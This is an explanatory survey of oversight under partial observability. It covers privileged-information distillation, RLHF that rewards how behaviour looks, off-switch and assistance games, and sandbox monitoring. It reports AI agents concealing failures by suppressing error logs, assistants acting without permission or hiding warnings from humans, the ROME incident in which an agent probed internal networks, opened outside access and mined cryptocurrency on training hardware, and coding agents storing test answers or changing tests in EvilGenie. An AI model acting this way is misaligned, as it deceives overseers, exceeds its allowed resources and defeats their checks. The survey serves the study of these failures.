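*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how many training episodes and how much computing time a student needs. They prove that copying a teacher who sees the state can leave the student short of the best policy even with unlimited data. Copying does work under what they call the deterministic filter condition, which requires that the first observation determine the first state, and that the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine each later state.

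Under this condition, the student can track the true state using only its own observations. It learns to do this during training, when the true state is available for comparison, and then applies the teacher's policy to the state it has inferred. The number of episodes and the computing time required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The party with fixed chairs meets the condition if the robot's movements are predictable, but the party where guests draw chairs by lot and the two-door problem do not.

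For critics, Cai and colleagues instead assume that different beliefs about the state lead to measurably different observations. Even then, if standard assumptions about which problems are hard are true, the usual asymmetric actor-critic method can need more than polynomially many episodes, because it does so little computation in each one. Their version first uses the true states to learn to estimate a belief state, then updates the policy for all short histories at once instead of only those it has just sampled.

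This version needs only polynomially many episodes. Its computing time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Without privileged information, the best guarantees the paper cites for such problems are quasi-polynomial in both episodes and time.

### Showing a language model the solution

A language model can be both teacher and student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can judge its own attempts with the help of a worked solution, a demonstration or a failed test, while learning to work without that help. This is called on-policy self-distillation, where "on-policy" means the student trains on text it wrote itself.

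Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, applied the method to maths problems. The student receives a problem x and writes an answer ŷ, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The teacher receives x and a reference solution y*, but writes nothing. At each position n, it gives a probability for every possible next token, given what the student has written so far. Training minimises

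L = E[ Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n) ) ]

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and D measures how much they differ. Only the student changes during training, while the teacher remains a frozen copy of the original model.

The usual alternative is to give the solution to a grader. In a method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the grader compares each final answer with the reference. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, but gives every token in an answer the same credit. If the answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them. Hidden tests of program code, covered in a later section, can serve as graders in the same way.

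Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on three sets of competition problems. Self-distillation raised the average accuracy of the smallest, 1.7-billion-parameter model from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO raised it to 37.7%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, self-distillation raised accuracy from 61.8% to 64.8%, and GRPO raised it to 64.0%. These figures use the best checkpoint for each test. At the end of training, the self-distilled models scored 42.5% and 63.4%. Self-distillation used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens each.

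Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained agents for customer service and travel planning using a teacher that saw records of a stronger model's actions but not its reasoning. In their main method, teacher and student train together, and the teacher loses reward for behaviour the student would be unlikely to produce, which keeps the teacher close to what the student can learn. The method did better than the standard approach of imitating the stronger model and then training with rewards, even when that approach had access to the stronger model's full reasoning.

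### A loss that training cannot remove

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the imitation gap also exists in self-distillation. Their Theorem 1 splits the loss into two parts:

L = L* + I(Yₜ; R | X, Y_<t)

L* measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's predictions averaged over all the solutions the teacher might have received. The second term, which the student can't reduce, is the mutual information between the next token and the solution R. It measures how much the solution changes the teacher's predictions. If the token were a choice between two doors, the teacher would put all its probability on one door and the best imitator would put half on each, leaving a loss of 1 bit that more training couldn't remove.

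A constant term doesn't change the average direction of training. Yang and colleagues argue that the harm comes from individual examples, which each pull the student towards one particular solution. These pulls cancel out on average, but in practice they can accumulate until the student has memorised links between problems and their solutions. In their experiments, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Meanwhile, the student's answers referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that it didn't have. In one answer, it questioned its own calculation because the calculation supposedly didn't match this imaginary solution.

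The remedy uses both a grader and a teacher. The grader determines whether the tokens in an answer become more or less likely, and the teacher affects only the size of each change. This method beat the original model by 4.69% on average across five tests that combine images and text, and it remained stable for longer than self-distillation.

### A teacher that has no need to check

The teacher who knows where the prize is never looks, and a model that already has the solution has little reason to check its work. This matters for "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and often stop to reconsider. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation with full solutions lowered the average scores of all five thinking models they tested, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. For the smallest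 model, Qwen3-1.7B, they also tried a larger teacher:

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 37.2% |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |

The larger teacher helped only when it did not have the solution. In one answer that turned out to be correct, the student began a correction with the word "but". The teacher with the solution gave that word a probability roughly 300,000 times lower than the student did. After self-distillation, the frequency of words such as "check" and "verify" fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens across the five models.

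Kaur and colleagues do not claim that less checking caused the lower scores, and later evidence makes that explanation less likely. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that informed teachers discouraged words associated with checking both in training that helped students and in training that harmed them. Relaxing this pressure hardly changed how often students used the words.

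Whether training helped depended on the kind of answer the student wrote during it. In two model families, students improved when they trained on short, direct answers and got worse when they trained on long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, which fell from 59.1% to 53.2% after training with thinking on but scored 59.0% after training with it off. Zhao and colleagues also turned thinking off for the student during training, which may explain their better results.

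The form of the privileged information also matters. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning shrank towards nothing when the text given to the teacher left out the model's own thinking. When the text included that thinking, reasoning grew longer and accuracy was highest. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced full solutions with short descriptions of the problem or the method. The best descriptions beat full solutions by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, but not for the smallest model.

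Kaur and colleagues found that showing a teacher the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution, and Tian and colleagues found the two within 0.2 points of each other for the larger models. These results don't support *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), which ranks the final answer as the riskiest thing to show a teacher because the student may memorise it.

### How much of the gain comes from the solution

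The teacher's solution may matter less than it seems. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a solution and told it that the solution was for a different problem, which was true. With Qwen3-8B, this beat giving the correct solution by 10.8, 10.7 and 9.4 points on three tests. But not every text worked, and physics examples made the student much worse at maths.

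Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same pattern. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.6% on four maths tests before training. Training raised this to 59.5% when the teacher was given the correct solutions, 67.6% when it was given solutions to other problems, and 60.3% when it was given no solution but had thinking switched on.

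A likely explanation is that the student is recovering abilities the model already had. On one test, the best of these students rose from 25.0% to 71.9%, and Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8% for the original model with thinking switched on. Training may have made the student answer more as it would in thinking mode, which doesn't require learning anything from the solutions.

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much training with the correct solution improves scores over training without it. For Qwen3-1.7B, a polished solution added 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For SmolLM3-3B, a full record of the reasoning added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every version scored below the original model.

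A model can also supply its own privileged information. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, gave the teacher one of the student's own correct answers and had it guide the student through a failed attempt at the same problem. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6%, 0.8 points more than when the teacher was given reference solutions. Smaller models did better overall with reference solutions, perhaps because their own correct answers were less reliable.

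### Rules that depend on the hidden fact

A student that never sees the solution to a maths problem can still work it out from the problem, but when guests choose their seats at random, the party robot can't work out a guest's age from anything it observes. In the earlier illustration, a quarter of the guests are minors, a delivery earns 1 point, and serving alcohol to a minor loses 10. A teacher who sees ages serves beer to every adult and to no minors. A robot that copies this teacher serves beer to each guest with probability ¾, whatever their age. Three quarters of the minors therefore get beer, and the robot loses about 1.1 points per guest.

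If a critic or a grader knows the ages instead, the robot learns to serve no beer and earns 0, as it did with a restraining bolt. A critic that knows the ages may help the robot learn this in fewer episodes, but it cannot teach the robot to serve only the adults.

Suppose the robot can now ask for identification but loses 0.1 points each time it does. With an informed critic or grader, it can learn to ask every guest and serve only the adults, which earns 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 points per guest. A robot that copies the informed teacher will never ask, because the teacher already knows who is an adult and never asks.

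## When the overseer lacks information the agent has

The overseers in earlier sections mostly knew something the agent did not, but the reverse is also common. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging the attempts from video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. The user of a coding agent is in a similar position when the agent runs many commands and the user reads only a short log.

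### Training on how good the behaviour looks

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train many language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of behaviours, a program infers the value of each behaviour from their choices, and the agent learns to maximise the inferred value.

In the model, the agent sees the full state of the world. Its behaviour produces a sequence of states s with a true return G(s), which is the total reward by the human evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only a sequence of observations O(s), such as a log, and forms a belief B(s′ | o). This belief gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might lie behind the observations o. The evaluator then compares two logs by the return they expect from each, and prefers o to o′ with probability

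σ( β · (expected return given o − expected return given o′) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The larger β is, the more consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking log.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the program infers the observed return instead of the true one (up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy):

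G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over all sequences s′. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average observed return. Training maximises J_obs, which measures how good the behaviour looks.

The two averages can differ because the evaluator's belief doesn't depend on which policy the agent learns. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, though they consider this case unrealistic. Such an evaluator would know exactly how often a failure occurs when the log is silent.

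### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each sequence, the overestimation error is the amount by which the behaviour looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

- E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors under a policy π. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the policy with the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher observed return than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has a lower underestimation error but a lower true return than the reference. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which informs the advisor but leaves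 no time to plan the next steps.

Neither definition mentions intentions. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, the policy that misled its supervisor consisted of nine numbers and had no model of that supervisor. A policy can also inflate its apparent performance without such a model. A later section discusses whether language models reason about what their graders reward.

Theorem 4.5 gives conditions under which training on partial observations leads to at least one of these failures. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs, and π* one that maximises J. If each state always produces the same observation, π_obs does not maximise J, and π* does not maximise J_obs, then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

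The proof rests on one identity. For any sequence, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J. The right-hand side is therefore larger for π_obs, and so is the left-hand side:

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

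At least one of the brackets must be positive. If the left one is positive, π_obs has a higher overestimation error and a higher observed return, which is deceptive inflation. If the right one is positive, π_obs has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return, which is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be small. A misleading appearance also doesn't always cause a loss. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the policy that looks best is the best one, even though it looks better than it is.

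### The silent log

Suppose an agent tries to install some software and fails. To the evaluator, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and one that the agent conceals by discarding the error message is worth −6, because the evaluator also dislikes the concealment. If the agent had done nothing, the outcome would be worth 0. The log shows no error either after a concealed failure or when the agent does nothing.

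If a silent log makes the evaluator 90% confident that the agent touched nothing, its observed return is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

Concealment therefore scores 4.4 points more than an honest failure, although its true score is 1 point lower. An agent that really left the system alone also scores −0.6, which is below its true score.

If the evaluator suspects concealment with probability p, a silent log scores −6p, so concealing a failure scores better than revealing it as long as p is below 5/6. Giving concealed failures a lower score reduces this limit. At −10, for example, it would be 1/2. But this also lowers the score of every silent log, including those that conceal nothing.

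These numbers come from a longer example by Lang and colleagues, in which an agent installs graphics drivers and can then stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. CUDA is a software package that needs the drivers. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation another 10. The table gives the average true and observed returns for two combinations of the chance that CUDA installs successfully and the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log.

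| | Stop after drivers | Try with normal logging | Try with errors suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success, 50% suspicion: true | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 50% success, 50% suspicion: observed | −2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% success, 90% suspicion: true | 1.0 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 10% success, 90% suspicion: observed | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training picks the attempt with errors suppressed, which is deceptive inflation. The second case leads to overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator would take the silence for a concealed failure, so training picks an installation that fails nine times in ten, just to show the agent isn't hiding anything.

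Making the evaluator more or less suspicious wouldn't solve the second case. To the evaluator, an attempt with errors suppressed looks exactly like stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds, so it always has a higher observed return than stopping.

Trust can also mislead training. In another of their examples, the agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. An evaluator who trusts that silence means success gives the agent credit for installing NumPy even if it never tries, so the agent learns to skip the installation. With a distrustful evaluator, the agent learns to print a long log that the evaluator would prefer not to read.

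Sometimes the agent won't learn to pursue the good outcome, however the evaluator answers the comparisons. Suppose a good outcome and a bad one look identical to the evaluator, a mediocre one looks different, and attempts at the good outcome occasionally end in the mediocre one. If the evaluator prefers the appearance that the good and bad outcomes share, the agent learns to pursue the bad one, because it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator prefers the mediocre outcome's appearance, the agent learns to pursue the mediocre outcome.

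### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the training program had access to the evaluator's beliefs, it could attribute the feedback to what the evaluator thought had happened. The approval of the robot hand would then count in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes how much the program can learn this way. If G is the true return, another return function fits all the feedback equally well exactly when it equals G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ is a sum of rewards for individual states that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. The set of all such G′ is called the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to a constant, and training on that feedback leads to a policy that is optimal under G.

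In the NumPy example, the ambiguity contains only zero. Only one pair of sequences looks the same to the evaluator, and feedback on the other sequences provides enough information about individual states to distinguish that pair.

The CUDA example is harder, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks the agent suppressed errors in half of all successes. Adding 20 points to those successes and subtracting 20 from the others leaves every average, and therefore every comparison, unchanged. A program that used these values would train the agent to suppress errors, even if its model of the evaluator's beliefs was exactly right.

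Lang and colleagues tested four settings of these two examples with a simulated evaluator, training ten times in each. Standard RLHF never found the truly optimal policy. A version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the CUDA setting with 50% success and 50% suspicion, the agent still concealed its failures. The theory also predicts ambiguity for the other CUDA setting, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck.

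The researchers also varied the evaluator's trust and the penalties under standard RLHF. In the CUDA example, the agent switched between concealment and normal logging exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, all but four of the results matched. These experiments support the mathematics in problems with about seven states. But the researchers wrote the evaluator's beliefs themselves, so the results don't show that a program could infer what real evaluators believe.

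If there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. But people do not assign a probability to every possible history of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people believe about the features they care about.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. They assume that a person values behaviour by a list of features, such as whether some code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature ω has a value R(ω), which the training program doesn't know. The true return of a behaviour s and the evaluator's score for an observation o are then

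G(s) = Σ λ_ω(s) · R(ω) and G_obs(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) · R(ω),

where λ_ω(s) is how strongly feature ω is really present and ε_ω(o) is how strongly the evaluator believes it to be. The program is supposed to know λ and ε.

In one example, an evaluator scores several pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice. The scores contain no information about how bad flaws are, so a return function that rewards flaws fits the feedback as well as the true one does. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first flaw.

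For example, suppose the evaluator gives 3 points to valid code that seems to have no flaw and −7 to valid code with a flaw they notice. The program can infer that a flaw lowers the score by 10 points. When the evaluator misses a flaw in valid code and gives it 3 points, the program can correct the score to −7. This requires the program to know that the flaw is there and that the evaluator missed it.

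Theorem 2.11 generalises the example. The feedback determines the true return if the feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of the strengths the evaluator perceived in some set of observations. The feedback can therefore determine the true return even if the evaluator is wrong about many cases, as long as their beliefs vary enough between cases and the program has access to those beliefs.

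Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, but Lang and Forré show that a more general model can replace the exact one (Theorem 3.2). This works if the general model can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the exact model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Making the model more general helps meet the first requirement but can make the second harder to meet, because a more general model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one.

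Lang and Forré propose the internal activity of a large AI model as a possible source of such a model, because researchers can often read human concepts from that activity with simple linear formulas. To estimate what the evaluator believes, researchers could ask the AI model to consider the material as a typical human evaluator would. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. An AI model that imitates a person's answers may still represent the flaw internally, in which case its activity would not reflect what the person believes.

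### A helpful agent that doesn't wait for permission

An overseer who can't judge everything might still keep the power to stop the agent. The off-switch game, introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, gave some reason to think so. In that game, an AI assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or stop the action. An assistant that wants what the human wants, but is unsure what that is, always does best by waiting if the human is rational and knows everything the assistant knows.

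Garber and colleagues drop the last condition. In their partially observable off-switch game, the human and the assistant each see only part of the state. They keep the other favourable assumptions: both receive the same payoff, the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, both know the rules of the game, and they play one round. The table gives the payoffs for running the code in the file-deletion example from the first section. The human knows the row, the assistant knows the column, and all four cells are equally likely.

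| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from the code and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1.

Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs code for version 1.0 at once and waits only with code for version 2.0, while the human again agrees only if the computer runs version 2.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. When the assistant waits, the human can now infer that the code is for version 2.0. However, the human can no longer stop the assistant from running old code on a new computer, which loses 1 point.

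Proposition 4.3 states that if the assistant's observations are redundant given the human's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits and the human makes the decision. If the human's observations are redundant given the assistant's, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits and makes the decision itself.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the overseer more information can make the assistant wait less often (Proposition 4.9). In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant should always wait if the human knows only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If the human knows the full version number, the best policies have the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. The extra information allows a better combination of decisions, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone. Giving the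 assistant less information can also make it wait less often (Proposition 4.11).

An assistant that can tell the human everything it observes never needs to act without permission. In the original example, if the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the average would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But if an assistant can send only a limited number of messages, adding one more can change the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

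These results concern optimal behaviour in small games built to prove a point, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations occur in practice. They also warn that the payoff in the game may leave out some of what people care about. For example, an overseer might reasonably accept 1 point instead of 1.75 to keep control over every action. When the agent's goals also differ from the overseer's, the problem becomes one for contract theory. A later section discusses this theory, which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies to teams of language models.

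### A helpful agent that hides something

The off-switch game is a kind of assistance game, in which an assistant tries to maximise the human's payoff without being sure what the human wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies such games when both sides see only part of the world and the assistant can affect what the human sees. According to Garber and colleagues' summary, even an assistant with no goals of its own can then have reason to tamper with the human's observations. They add that this incentive arises in an idealised setting, which suggests that it comes from partial observability and not from a fault in the training algorithm.

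For example, an installer might sometimes print a warning. Half of these warnings are harmless, and continuing then gains 5 points. The other half are serious, and continuing loses 10. A human who sees a warning expects 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.5 from continuing, so they cancel and get 0. The assistant can tell the two kinds apart. If it hides the harmless warnings and cancels the installation after the serious ones, the human gets 2.5 points on average.

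In this case the human benefits from not seeing the warnings, but an overseer who reads only the log cannot tell this agent from one that conceals its failures.

The assistant hides warnings here because the human ignores what the assistant's choices reveal. A human who knew that the assistant cancels after every serious warning could safely continue whenever it didn't cancel, and would get the same 2.5 points while seeing every warning. Garber and colleagues prove that more information never lowers the two sides' payoff when both play optimally, but that giving the human more information can lower it when the human ignores what the assistant's choice reveals.

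### Overseers who see different facts

Often each side has information that the other lacks. The party robot may know that it dropped a snack on the floor, while its overseer knows the guests' ages. The overseer will notice when the robot serves wine to a minor. But it can't tell a dropped snack from a clean one, so it gives both the same reward. If fetching a new snack takes time, the robot will learn to serve the one from the floor.

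In the notation of the first section, the overseer's judgement can depend only on f_O, so the overseer must judge two states of the world the same way whenever f_O is the same for both. An extra feature helps by distinguishing states that used to look the same. A camera to the side of the robot hand would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball, but not whether the hand was squeezing the ball too hard.

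A feature that separates two states only some of the time may not be enough. Suppose the evaluator of the silent log adds a check of the system that detects a concealed failure with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator treats a passed check as proof that nothing is wrong, concealment has an observed return of −6d. An honest failure still scores −5, so the check makes concealment the worse choice only if d is greater than 5/6. With a weaker check, the agent still learns to conceal, and the evaluator is more confident that nothing is wrong when a concealed failure passes.

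Giving the overseer more information also doesn't help if the agent can't represent what the overseer cares about. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot carrying a mug of coffee, which may consider the efficiency of its movement and the mug's orientation. They argue that robots often fail to learn the features that matter to people, and that designers should work directly on this problem as well as on the task.

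Suppose the robot's owner also wants the mug kept away from a laptop, but the robot's features don't include the laptop. The robot offers a path of 1 metre over the laptop and one of 1.4 metres around it, and the owner chooses the longer one. The robot can represent only the difference in length, so it concludes that its owner likes longer paths. It will then take detours across an empty table, and may still carry the mug over the laptop if the longer path leads there. Although the owner saw everything relevant and answered honestly, more answers of this kind would only make the robot more confident in the wrong explanation.

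A human and a robot can receive the same image and still work with different features. *What Matters to You?* (2023) models this by having each turn the image into a different internal representation. The human's representation contains what matters to them about the task, and the robot has to find its own representation before it can learn a reward. In Lang and Forré's terms, the robot's features are rich enough if a linear formula can translate them into the human's features and also preserve the human's beliefs about what they see. The mug robot's features aren't rich enough, because no formula based on path length and the angle of the mug can give the distance to the laptop.

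People can help a robot acquire the missing features. According to *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), earlier methods let people select or build features, or judge which behaviours are similar, but needed a handwritten list of features or simple inputs such as positions. Another approach worked with images but needed a reward for each one, which isn't available when the robot has to learn the reward. The paper instead uses people's preferences to adjust how the robot represents images. This can teach the robot about the laptop, which the owner can see and reacts to, but not about a hairline crack in the mug that the owner has never noticed.

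## Monitoring agents in sandboxes with signals outside their training

An agent that runs commands on a computer can delete files, misuse a network or tie up expensive hardware. Developers therefore usually train and test such agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes a system that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Each task gets its own sandbox, so a crash or a damaged file stays inside it, and a separate program limits which outside addresses the agent can reach.

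Because developers control the machines, they can also collect facts that appear neither in the agent's observations nor in its reward:

- Telemetry consists of records of system activity, such as network traffic, that other programs collect while the agent works.
- A held-out test checks the agent's work on cases the agent cannot see.
- A planted trap is a deliberate opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the answers, together with a monitor that records whether the agent uses it.

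| Signal | What it can establish | What it misses | Use in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telemetry | Certain activity took place on a certain machine at a certain time | The reason for the activity, and anything that looks normal in the records | Often none, though developers may design new training data in response |
| Held-out test | The work gives a wrong result on a case the agent hasn't seen | How the agent produced the work, and why it failed | Often the reward itself, sometimes only an evaluation |
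| Planted trap | The agent opened or used the planted item | All other cheating, and the agent's reasons | None in the studies below |

A held-out test relies on hidden facts, namely the test cases, while a planted trap relies on a hidden check, since the agent can see the file but not the monitor. With telemetry, an agent usually knows what it has sent over the network but may not know that a firewall is recording it.

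The last column matters because training can adapt an agent to any signal that affects its reward, as it did in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.

### The ROME incident

ROME is a language model that the Alibaba-affiliated team trained to carry out programming and other computer tasks over many steps. Its training included reinforcement learning in sandboxes. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

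The developers first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes contained the commands that led to the traffic. In one case, the agent had opened a connection that could give an outside computer access to a cloud server. It had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and the tasks did not require it.

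The training curves had shown no sign of the problem. Such curves track measures like the agent's reward, which depends on the task, so an agent that completes its task and also mines cryptocurrency can get the same reward as one that only completes the task. The firewall detected the traffic, but the developers needed the logs to determine whether a task had called for it. They also needed the logs to link the traffic to a particular episode, because with thousands of sandboxes running, some episode is under way at almost any moment, and a match in timing is weak evidence on its own.

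In response, the developers analysed their logs and grouped the problems under safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. They built tasks with hidden security pitfalls, such as a code-editing task that might lead the agent to change protected system files. For each task, they produced an example of safe behaviour to use in later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported in March 2026 that the researchers had also tightened the restrictions on the model. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios' requests for comment.

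In their short account, the developers don't give the number of incidents, describe the tasks, reproduce the logs or include a test of whether the new training data solved the problem. They also don't say whether the sandboxes' network limits were in force at the time. They call the behaviour a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning, but they don't report that it became more common as training went on or that it increased the reward, either of which would be evidence for this.

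Readers who discussed the paper online suggested other explanations. One is that the agent installed a malicious software package, which then mined the cryptocurrency and opened the connection. Letting an outside computer in would help an intruder much more than an agent already running on a cloud server. The developers said the agent itself issued the relevant commands, which is evidence against this explanation, though installing a package is also a command. Readers also suggested that the agent treated the sandbox as an obstacle to its task and was looking for more resources to complete it.

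It is also unclear which model was acting, because the developers describe the incident in their section on training data, and they used several models to generate that data. The full logs would probably settle most of these questions. The word "freed" in Axios' headline might suggest that the model copied itself to another computer, but nothing in the account indicates that it did.

### An honest bug and a special-cased answer

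Developers run tests to check whether a program is correct, which a firewall can't do. If the agent can see every test, it can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Held-out tests make this harder. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark in which many tasks come with public checks that the agent can run while it works, but the grading relies mostly on hidden cases, so the agent can't tune its solution to them.

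But a failed held-out test doesn't prove the agent cheated. Suppose the task is to write a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except century years that aren't divisible by 400. The agent can see tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024, and the overseer holds out tests for 1900, 2028 and 2031.

| Program | Visible tests | 1900 (not a leap year) | 2028 (leap year) | 2031 (not a leap year) |
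| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the full rule | 3 of 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Answers "yes" if the year is divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Answers "yes" only for 2000 and 2024 | 3 of 3 | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The program in the second row has an honest bug, because its author forgot the exception for century years. The one in the third row just stores the answers to the visible tests. Both pass all the visible tests and two of the three held-out ones. If the overseer had held out only 1900 and 2031, the program with stored answers would have passed every test and the one with the honest bug would have failed.

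The choice of held-out tests affects what a failure means. If ten years were drawn at random, the honest program would pass all ten about 93% of the time and the one with stored answers about 6% of the time, so a failure would be strong evidence of special-casing. But people who write tests often choose unusual cases like 1900 because they reveal honest bugs, and failing one of those is weaker evidence of special-casing.

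### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) studied how well held-out tests detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers used 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, a test program and some of the test cases. The researchers held out a random 30% of the cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

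They sorted the solutions into three classes, each with an expected explanation:

- Solutions that passed all tests should be correct.
- Solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test might be reward hacking.
- Solutions that failed a visible test should be honest but wrong.

To check these explanations, the researchers also looked for changes to the test files, had language models judge the code, and then reviewed suspicious solutions themselves. They counted stored answers and rigged tests as reward hacking, and put "heuristic" solutions in a separate category. A heuristic solution might solve small inputs correctly and return 0 for all large ones.

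For 145 of the problems, the tests accepted every valid answer. The three commercial coding agents produced these results on them:

| Solution | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
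| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
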